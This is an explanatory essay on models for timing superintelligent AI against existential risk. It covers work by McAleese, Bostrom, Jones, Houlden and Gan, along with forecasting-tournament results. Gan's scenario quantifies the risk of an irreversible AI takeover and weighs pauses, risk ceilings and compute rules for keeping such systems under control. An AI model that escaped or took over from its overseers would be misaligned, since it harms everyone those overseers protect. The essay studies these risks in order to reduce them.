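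Risks are also not spread evenly over a century. In an example from GiveWell, advanced AI would arrive in 2050 and nanotechnology in 2060. Bringing AI forward to 2045 would not reduce the danger from nanotechnology, because safe AI would have arrived first anyway. Delaying AI until 2065 would expose humanity to all of that danger. For risks like this, whether AI arrives first matters more than how many years sooner or later it arrives.

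### Which danger should come first

Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* examines the order of arrival using estimates from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would remove about one percentage point. The state risks (natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage) together add about 0.003 percent a year on Ord's estimates, roughly 300 times less than a year of research would remove. If these were the only other dangers, the world could accept a very long delay. McAleese mentions a thousand years, which would add about 3 percent at that rate.

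The risk from other new technologies is a more serious reason to hurry. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in thirty from engineered pandemics, one in thirty from unforeseen man-made dangers, and one in fifty from other man-made dangers. McAleese combines these into roughly 8 percent, not far below Ord's 10 percent for AI. If superintelligence came first and turned out well, humanity might avoid most of this risk.

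Suppose the other dangers carry a combined existential risk of 8 percent, and the transition to AI carries a risk of 10 percent if it comes last. The probability of survival is then 0.92 × 0.90, or about 83 percent. If AI comes first and eliminates the other dangers, humanity does better as long as the risk from AI stays below about 17 percent. If each year of safety research lowers that risk by one percentage point, AI should come first only if this shortens preparation by less than about seven years.

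McAleese compares total risks over the century. He suggests that accelerating AI might be right if the other risks are larger than the risk from AI or are growing, and that delay is better if they are smaller or shrinking. The decision, however, depends on how much risk each year of delay adds and removes, which the totals don't show. If the 8 percent were spread evenly over the century, each year of delay would add less than 0.1 points, and a year of safety research would remove more than ten times that. But a technology with a 3 percent risk might arrive on a particular date. Delaying AI by one year would then do more harm than good if it pushed AI's arrival past that date, while a ten-year delay might still be worthwhile.

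McAleese would prefer to slow the other dangerous technologies too, so that delaying AI doesn't cause them to arrive first. He admits that the necessary coordination would be difficult. His assumption that the risk from AI falls by the same amount each year is also a guess. He expects the easy problems to run out, but he also expects more researchers to join the field and their work to become more relevant as the design of superintelligence becomes clearer. If each year of research instead removed the same proportion of the remaining risk, starting with about one percentage point in the first year, the risk after fifty years would be 18 percent rather than zero.

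### What a year of delay buys

The value of delay depends on safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers a technology's risk. McAleese's guess implies that a year of research initially removes 2 percent of the transition risk, and Beckstead's illustration implies about 3.5 percent. In Gan's scenario, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later risk, which compounds to about 64 percent a year.

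If the background risk is 0.2 percent and the transition risk is 20 percent, the timing rule gives a wait of 39 years and an 84 percent chance of survival with McAleese's rate. With Gan's rate, it gives a wait of about four and a half years and a 99 percent chance of survival. The rates are not strictly comparable, since Gan's describes work at a company whose AI systems can already automate software engineering. But all of them are guesses, and the waits they imply differ by decades.

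Gan's scenario begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The hazard rate per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−K)

where F is the capability of the company's best model, Ḟ is the speed at which it improves, and K is the accumulated stock of safety knowledge. h(F) is the state risk of running a model that capable, and k(F) is the transition risk of each advance.

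In this model, the risk from waiting therefore comes from AI systems that already exist, not from pandemics or nuclear war. Even at the start, it is about 2.8 percent a year, fourteen times the background risk of 0.2 percent used above. A month of safety research at that point still prevents much more risk than the delay adds, because nearly all the danger is still to come. At the usual level of safety research, waiting no longer reduces total risk after about 16 months of development. By then the existing AI system is very dangerous to keep running, and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

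The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the judgements behind this scenario "for the sake of example". They include the 18 months, a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, and a 40 percent risk under a strict system of risk limits. Gan represented that system as a twelve-month pause at the start and calculated how productive safety research must be for the pause to cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The figure of 8.3 percent a month is therefore a forecaster's opinion expressed in different units. Other forecasters start from much lower risks. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 percent.

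### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

The AI Futures Project suggests that a government might cap the existential risk from each AI company at, for example, 1 percent a month, as judged by independent assessors. It also estimates that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country halted, so a government worried that rivals would continue might allow at most a year's delay. Gan investigates whether a government can promise both a cap on risk and a deadline for development.

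The scenario caps the hazard rate at 4.92 percent a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Running the final model without any safety knowledge would produce a hazard rate about 57 times as high, so safety research must halve the hazard nearly six times. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay.

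That looks comfortable if safety research is as productive as Gan inferred. If its true productivity is less than 57 percent of that value, no policy can both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline. The government has to set both before it knows whether productivity is that low.

Gan's policy is to do safety research first and then follow the original development path. It keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the inferred value. The safety phase lasts a year and delays every stage of development by exactly that long. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development that would have needed half of the total needs only an eighth, which leaves seven-eighths for safety. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the inferred value, nobody knows whether any policy can keep both promises.

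The policy's 8 percent risk of catastrophe assumes 69 percent productivity. At the full inferred value, the risk is 2 percent. Customers receive no AI services for 30 months, but they lose only 13 percent of the value of five years of services, because the services are by far the most valuable at the end, when the models are best. If the government could rule out any productivity below the inferred value, it could keep the risk at 8 percent by having the company spend seven and a half months on safety before resuming development. Customers would then lose about 4 percent of the five-year value.

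A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would run a 77 percent risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed, so the ceiling alone would not make the world safe. The policies above do much better because they stay far below the ceiling for most of the time. A limit on cumulative risk would control the danger more directly, but it would conflict with the deadline in the same way.

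It may not be best to do safety research first. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown is most valuable late in development, when the risk of going too fast is higher and more capable AI can help with the safety work. Gan tests this with a twelve-month pause. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of development, an immediate pause is still best. Waiting about nine months is better only if half of the early safety knowledge also becomes useless as models advance. Even then, an immediate pause lowers the risk from 75 percent to 30 percent, and waiting for the best moment lowers it only a little further, to 27 percent.

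The benefit of an immediate pause depends heavily on early research remaining relevant to later models. Under a policy of doing research for a year and then following the original path, losing half of the knowledge gained would raise the required research productivity above the inferred value.

### Regulating computing power instead of risk

Regulators can't directly measure a company's hazard rate, so it may be easier to regulate how companies use their computers. The AI Futures Project gives the example of requiring companies to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on customers and 25 percent on published safety research. Such a rule makes the dates of development fairly predictable, whatever safety research achieves, but leaves the risk uncertain. A ceiling on risk limits the risk but makes the dates less predictable. In Gan's scenario, the company that slows down just enough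 to obey the ceiling falls about two years behind if productivity is half the inferred value, and more than four years behind if it is a quarter.

If safety research achieves nothing, a version of the spending rule that delays development by a year raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another of the AI Futures Project's proposals would restrict companies to older models when they use AI to help with AI research. Gan's version of this rule raises the risk by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes when the models are most dangerous.

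In this model, a pause can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything during it. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so the company later moves through the dangerous levels of capability more quickly. A twelve-month pause at the start therefore lowers the risk by 4.7 points, but one that begins after about month 13 raises it.

This result requires transition risk to rise only in proportion to speed (ζ = 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model). If risk rises more steeply than that, the rush after the pause could increase the overall risk. McAleese adds that a stockpile of cheap, powerful hardware would let more organisations build a superintelligence, including some too poor to employ a safety team.

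Someone would also have to check that companies used the reserved computing power for safety. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, because most projects will probably do some of both. It proposes making companies publish the code and results of everything they run on the reserved computing power. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would then be funding research that its competitors could copy. But companies might also keep their newest methods out of the published experiments, and would then learn less from the safety research about the models they were building.

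## How the answer depends on what is valued

The waiting times so far were calculated by considering only whether humanity survives, but people also grow old and die during the wait. Suppose two people agree that the background risk is 0.2 percent a year, that introducing superintelligent AI today would carry a 20 percent risk of extinction, and that safety research lowers this risk at a rate of 10 percent a year. The first person cares only about humanity's survival, so by the timing rule she should wait 23 years. The second wants the people now alive to live as long as possible, and he expects a successful AI to stop ageing. Under a model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the second person should wait three and a half months.

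People who take a person-affecting view count only the interests of those who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. People who take an impersonal view also count the value of those who may or may not come to exist. Each group has good reason to think the other's policy terrible. The first can object that waiting 23 years would cut the life expectancy of people now alive from about 1,120 years to about 790. The second can object that hurrying would cut humanity's chance of survival from 93.6 percent to 80.5 percent.

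### Why delay hardly matters on the impersonal view

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* makes the impersonal case for putting safety ahead of speed. If humanity could one day settle other star systems, every year of delay wastes energy and matter that could have supported enormous numbers of happy lives. But those resources will last for billions of years, so even a very long delay loses only a small fraction of them, while extinction loses them all. For example, starting ten million years late would shorten a billion-year future by 1 percent. Bostrom estimated that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

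He concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk above everything else, which is the thought behind maxipok.

The ten-million-year figure shows only how little delay matters in itself, because the calculation assumes that waiting adds no risk. It is not a recommendation to pause for that long. At a background risk of 0.2 percent a year, about five years of waiting would cancel the one-percentage-point reduction in risk.

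It also assumes that a happy life in a billion years counts for as much as one today. Economists usually discount the future, giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, each year of delay takes about 1 percent off the value of the whole future. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of one year instead of ten million.

### How long people alive now should wait

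Bostrom's 2026 paper starts with a choice between introducing superintelligence immediately and never introducing it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the AI goes well, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the AI kills everyone, introducing it raises life expectancy when

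(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below 97 percent is acceptable. If the AI would add only 20 years of life, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years would also be twice as good as life today, it rises to 67 percent.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient considering risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because a player can stay safe by not pulling the trigger, while people who decline to build superintelligence still die.

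Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so Bostrom also tries a version in which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. He takes the rate of decline from health economics studies. The rate is low and reduces the two thresholds only to about 93 and 26 percent.

When waiting makes the AI safer, the best time to introduce it follows a rule very like the earlier one. If m₀ is the annual risk of death now, m₁ is the risk after a successful introduction, and r is the rate of safety progress, waiting stops paying once the transition risk falls to

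p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The annual risk of death replaces the background risk. Bostrom sets it at 2.5 percent, one divided by 40 years, which is more than twelve times the 0.2 percent in the opening example. This higher rate accounts for nearly all of the difference between 23 years and a few months.

The table gives the best waits from his formulas, first with no discounting, then with discounting at 3 percent a year, and finally with the same rate and life after AI twice as good as life now.

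| Risk if introduced today | Rate of safety progress per year | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 3.5 months | 2.4 years | None |
| 20% | 50% | 2.9 years | 3.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None |
| 50% | 10% | 9.5 years | 11.6 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years |

Discounting lengthens the waits because most of the extra life that AI offers lies centuries away, while the danger of dying in the attempt is near. Discounting had the opposite effect on the impersonal view, so it brings the two views closer together. A better quality of life after AI shortens the waits again. If that life would be good enough, a higher discount rate makes people want it sooner, because they are impatient for the improvement.

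Some of these waits are very sensitive to the assumptions. With a 50 percent risk and slow safety progress, the recommended wait goes from zero to 29 years and back to zero as the values change, even though every probability stays the same.

The model also exaggerates how many people die in the first years of waiting. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of a world population of about eight billion. The model's constant risk of 2.5 percent a year gives the right average lifespan but about three times as many early deaths. If the death rate among people now alive stayed at 0.8 percent, the second person in the opening example should wait about eleven years instead of three and a half months. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, because their death rate rises as they age. The 97 percent threshold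 doesn't change, because it depends only on total life expectancy.

A more detailed version assumes that safety research is moderately productive before the AI exists and much more productive once researchers can test the real system. The best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then often to build the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

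### Whose lives count for more

On the person-affecting view, the best time to launch the AI differs from person to person. With a 20 percent risk and safety progress of 10 percent a year, someone who expects to live another five years should want the AI at once, and would accept a risk of up to 66 percent. Someone with 70 years left should wait about five years. The poor and the unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain than people who are comfortable now.

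Bostrom argues that a society which gives extra weight to the worst off should introduce superintelligence earlier. The view that people gain little from living much beyond seventy would favour a later date, because the old would have little to gain from AI and the young would risk losing the decades that matter most. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it, and that people restored to youthful health would have good reason to go on living.

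He also considers people who care about others. Grandparents may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may prefer to hurry for their parents' sake. He expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. His argument covers only affection between people who are already alive, and leaves out any wish that humanity should continue.

### Objections to Bostrom's analysis

Bostrom says that he has left the impersonal analysis for future work and that his results don't support any particular policy by themselves. He also lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, move development to less scrupulous groups, or become a permanent ban. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could avoid many of these problems by using its lead for safety work, but he judges that any such lead is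 now only a few months.

The caveats did not satisfy the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the statement about future work a kind of deniability clause that lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then disown the recommendation if anyone objects. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to analyse first, especially if a catastrophe might come before the second paper.

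Häggström also objects that the model leaves out what people want. He expects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to a thousand. An advocate of the model might reply that these people misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström considers such paternalism unacceptable when everyone's life is at stake. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

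Other critics made similar complaints when Bostrom posted the paper online, and he answered some of them. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view and was worth working out separately. His earlier papers followed the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments decide. In his opinion, governments behave more as if they were serving their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

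This last reply seems true, but it isn't enough to defend the model. The advice to hurry depends on giving the future almost no weight, and a person can care much less about future generations than about the living and still care whether there are any. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the opening example, this lengthens the best wait from three and a half months to nearly eleven years. The transition risk falls from 19 percent to 7 percent, and humanity's chance of survival rises to 91 percent, close to the 93.6 percent that someone who cared only about survival could achieve.

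Another objection is that, measured by average life expectancy, a 97 percent chance that everybody dies is no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people. Bostrom accepts this in a footnote, saying that the risk could also stand for the expected fraction of the population killed. Yet few people would support a policy that killed 97 percent of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years, even though it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. On the impersonal view, a 97 percent chance of extinction is also far worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people, because the surviving 3 percent could rebuild.

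Critics also complained that Bostrom treats other routes to longer life as a side issue. He shows that it is better to wait longer for superintelligence if medicine can greatly reduce mortality without it, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. If it is likely, people now alive have less reason to risk developing superintelligence soon.

### How much extra wealth is worth

Long life is only one of the benefits that AI might bring. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) begins with a planner for whom economic growth is AI's only benefit. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g and humanity faces an extinction hazard rate δ. After T years, each person's consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that consumption then stays constant forever.

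The planner has to decide how long to run the AI. One more year brings extra consumption in the proportion g, and a probability δ of losing everyone's life. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the well-being that a person gets from consuming c, and u′(c) is the gain from consuming slightly more. The planner should keep the AI running as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, and stop when

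v(c) = g/δ

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption (v ≈ 6). Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year at a risk of 1 percent a year, so g/δ is 10. The planner then runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

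How rich that is depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, and so does v. For v to rise from 6 to 10, the logarithm has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. At 10 percent a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. v reaches 10 when c is 11/7, so consumption has to grow by only 57 percent. This planner has the same beliefs about the AI as the other planner, but runs it for four and a half years and accepts a 4 percent risk of extinction.

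A small disagreement about risk can matter just as much. At a risk of 2 percent a year, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so neither planner ever switches the AI on. Jones stresses that he made up the 1 and 2 percent figures for illustration and that both are well within the range of expert uncertainty.

Under the same formula, people with low incomes should accept more risk for the sake of growth than people with high incomes, because v rises with consumption. A government that used the average American's value of life would be too cautious for many of the world's poor, and its decision would put their lives at risk too.

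### Why longer lives change the result

The journal version, Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024), addresses the same question of when to continue and when to stop. In the working paper, Jones also builds a second model, in which humanity faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept. "Infinite wealth" means consumption becomes infinite immediately. The last two columns assume that AI also cuts the mortality rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent.

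| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite wealth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth justifies only a 7 percent risk. With Jones's numbers, the average American's well-being is already 6, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7.

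Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Suppose wealth is already infinite, so only mortality can improve. The value the planner places on the future is then inversely proportional to the sum of the mortality rate and a net discount rate of 1 percent, which already allows for births. Halving mortality lowers this sum from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which raises the value of the future by a third. The planner would therefore accept a risk of up to 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent, to halve mortality. This effect accounts for most of the risk in the last two columns for γ of 2 or 3, and much the same effect produces Bostrom's results.

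Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the existential risk a planner would accept from AI. If AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk shrinks towards zero as the discount rate falls, because the future that could be lost becomes more valuable. If AI also halves mortality, a lower discount rate makes the acceptable risk much higher, raising it from 30 to 91 percent in one of Jones's examples with γ at 2.

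Population growth helps explain this. Births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population grows permanently faster, and a utilitarian planner counts every additional life. But the result doesn't depend on endless growth. Jones also imagines a world where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. The population eventually doubles, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to achieve this.

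Concern for the distant future can justify such a gamble in Jones's model, whereas *Astronomical Waste* concluded that the same concern justifies waiting for millions of years, because the two assume different alternatives. Jones's planner must either adopt the AI now or never have it, so refusing it loses the longer lives permanently. In Bostrom's 2003 argument, humanity can wait and still have nearly all the benefits. If people could adopt the same AI after a century of safety research, the longtermist case for accepting a 50 percent risk today would disappear. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk is still falling, and that his calculations apply once it can fall no further.

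The ceiling on well-being may also not be fixed. Houlden (2024), in an essay also called *The AI Dilemma*, reports Trammell's point that someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not buy antibiotics or a telephone, so new products may raise the ceiling. If they do, models that hold it fixed undervalue growth and would lead a planner who wants to maximise welfare to be too cautious.

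### Growth without AI, and the value of a pause

In Jones's first model, the economy grows only while the AI is running. Houlden instead assumes that it grows 2 percent a year without AI, and spreads the risk over time. With 10 percent growth from AI, a 1 percent annual risk and γ close to 1, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. The planner has less reason to accept the risk because some of the growth would happen without AI.

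Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers the AI's annual risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent, when the AI would bring 30 percent growth. In most of his cases, the pause reduces welfare because it delays the growth. It helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people grow richer, and if either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. A planner who values consumption in this way wants to run the AI for a long time, and so benefits from the lower risk for more years. The largest gain is 3.27 percent in the discounted value of the future, and typical losses are around 0.4 percent.

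Houlden originally found that when the planner could choose the length of the pause, not pausing was best in many cases. In August 2025 he reported that his program had found lengths that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones, but had missed quite different lengths that were better still. With the corrected program, pausing is best in some cases where he had originally found that it was not.

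The answer also depends on how much the future is discounted. Houlden notes that the White House has endorsed a rate of 2 percent a year and the British government 3.5 percent, while people who care most about the distant future would generally use less than 1 percent. In his model, a discount rate of 1 percent has exactly the same effect as a 1 percent annual risk of extinction from other causes. The choice of discount rate therefore matters as much as the estimate of that risk, but no evidence about dangers could settle which rate to use.

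### Spending on safety

People with different values may find it easier to agree on how much to spend on safety than on when to develop a technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, even if it were already low. The planner would still pay a remarkable amount if well-being had no upper limit. If nothing could eliminate the risk, the planner might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. The April 2026 version concludes that the world invests far too little in safety.

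People who don't care about future generations can reach a similar conclusion. Jones values a typical 40-year-old's remaining life at about ten million dollars, which is the source of his estimate that a year of life is worth 250,000 dollars. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, or two and a half years of average consumption. In a 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk, Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if people place no value on later generations.

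Better safety research would also narrow the disagreement about timing. If it lowered the transition risk at 50 percent a year instead of 10, the first person in the opening example should wait about eight years and the second about three. Humanity's best chance of survival would rise from 93.6 percent to 98, and the life expectancy of people now alive would rise from about 1,120 years to about 1,240 under the policy that suits them best. Both people in the example would therefore gain from spending that had this effect, but nobody knows how much money it would take, or whether any amount would be enough.

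## Why the probabilities are so uncertain

Most examples of the timing rule assumed a background risk of 0.2 percent a year for illustration. Insurers estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires. Nobody can do this for existential catastrophes, because none has happened, and if humanity had died out, nobody would be left to count. Estimates therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as humanity's survival so far, theoretical arguments, forecasters' judgement, and experiments on small parts of the problem.

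### What survival so far can show

Humanity's long survival puts an upper limit on the plausible risk of extinction from nature, because a high extinction rate would have made such long survival very unlikely. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculate that at a rate of one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is roughly one in a million, so they treat higher rates as almost certainly wrong. If we count the whole history of the genus *Homo*, about two million years, a rate of one in 870,000 a year would have given it only a one in ten chance of lasting until now, so the true rate is likely to be lower.

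But humanity's survival record is biased, because a species can study its record only if it has survived long enough to do so. If developing science always took 200,000 years, every scientist would find that their species had lasted at least that long, even if nearly all similar species had died out much earlier. The record could not then be used to estimate the risk of extinction. This kind of bias is called an observation selection effect.

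Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the bias and found that it matters little if science could have come early by luck. Suppose species typically go extinct after a thousand years, while science takes a million years on average to develop. The few species that develop science before dying out would typically do so in about a thousand years, so their scientists would find a record far shorter than our 200,000 years. When science depends on a single lucky step, the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two.

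The limits fail only if science almost never develops early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. They also compared the limits with events that had little effect on whether humans would exist to study them. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years, which is consistent with a low natural risk.

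The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, which excludes most dangers from technology. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. Applied to that record, the reasoning that gives a limit of one in 870,000 for natural risks would show only that the annual risk since 1945 is probably below 2.8 percent, fourteen times the 0.2 percent in the examples. A technology that doesn't exist yet has no record to reason from.

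A background risk of 0.2 percent a year is about 1,700 times the likely upper limit on natural risk, so nearly all of it would have to come from technology. With that background risk, an initial transition risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the timing rule gives a best wait of 23 years. If nature were the only other danger, at one in 870,000 a year, the best wait would be about 98 years.

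Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that man-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they admit that the evidence for man-made risks is much more speculative. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in that year alone was more than four times the limit of one in 14,000 for natural risks. This estimate rests on two guesses, Kennedy's odds and the chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction.

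### How an argument can fail

Without a record, people have to reason from theory. A physicist might calculate that a new particle accelerator has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability of catastrophe if the physicist's argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

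where X means that the catastrophe happens, A that the argument is sound, and ¬A that it is flawed. P(X|A) is the probability of X given A.

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance of a catastrophe that the argument wrongly ruled out is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the physicist's estimate. A more precise calculation wouldn't help, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

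The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and a paper can be wrong without being bad enough to retract. An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the arithmetic. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. A conclusion is more reliable when several independent arguments support it, because they would all have to be flawed for it to lose its support.

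Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for error nearly always raises an estimate very close to zero, because it has almost no room to fall. This is their reply to the objection that a flawed argument might just as easily exaggerate the danger. By the same reasoning, allowing for error lowers very high estimates. For example, if an argument that implies a 90 percent risk from AI has an even chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10 percent if it is flawed, the overall risk is 50 percent.

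The same correction applies to models that predict a high chance of survival. With Gan's rate of safety progress, the timing rule gave a 99 percent chance of survival. If there is a one in ten chance that the model is badly wrong, and survival would then be only 75 percent likely, the overall chance of survival falls to 96.6 percent. The risk of catastrophe is then more than three times what the model implied. The formula shows how much the overall risk depends on the risk if the argument fails, but that second risk has to be estimated separately and is usually harder to estimate than the original one.

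### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people who have thought carefully about the risks. The 2008 Oxford survey that Beckstead used collected the best guesses of people at a conference. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make predictions, ran a much more demanding exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were experts in relevant subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events in the near future.

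*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts to debate, and finally showed them the arguments of other groups. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers could not pay forecasters in 2100 for accurate predictions about extinction, so they offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For some questions, they also rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers.

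The table gives the median forecasts. The figures for catastrophe and extinction come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary of the results, and those for pathogens come from Clancy. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
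| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity by 2100 | 3.62% | 8.14% |

The extinction forecasts correspond to hazard rates of about 0.013 and 0.08 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100. The forecasts leave out other forms of existential catastrophe, such as a permanent tyranny. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risks, so the expert forecasts for pathogens reflect the opinions of very few people.

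*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) found that participants' estimates converged very little after months of argument, even though the tournament rewarded persuasion and participants exchanged millions of words. They disagreed most about AI. The experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI were much higher than the superforecasters' low estimates, and Karger and colleagues found it puzzling that neither group swayed the other.

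Clancy suspects that the experts are too pessimistic, because people who worry a lot about catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying it. The one-third of participants who worried most about AI gave a 0.14 percent chance that a natural event such as an asteroid impact or supervolcano would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the one-third who worried least gave 0.01 percent. Views about AI should have little bearing on estimates of natural risks, so some of the disagreement may come from general optimism or pessimism.

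He also notes that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts expected less danger. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4 percent, compared with 7 percent for the worst fifth. For experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. Clancy takes this as a sign that the people with lower estimates understood their opponents' arguments better. But people whose views are close to the consensus may find it easier to predict, whether or not the consensus is right.

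Clancy's last piece of evidence is an older study in which experts estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 expected attacks and their lowest to 1.23. One attack took place, which Clancy counts in favour of lower estimates. This is weak evidence, because if attacks happen independently, there was about a one in four chance of seeing no more than one even if the middle estimates were exactly right.

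### Checking forecasts against events

By September 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. Across four measures of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that occurred, and experts 24.6 percent. In July 2025, an AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 percent, and experts 8.6 percent.

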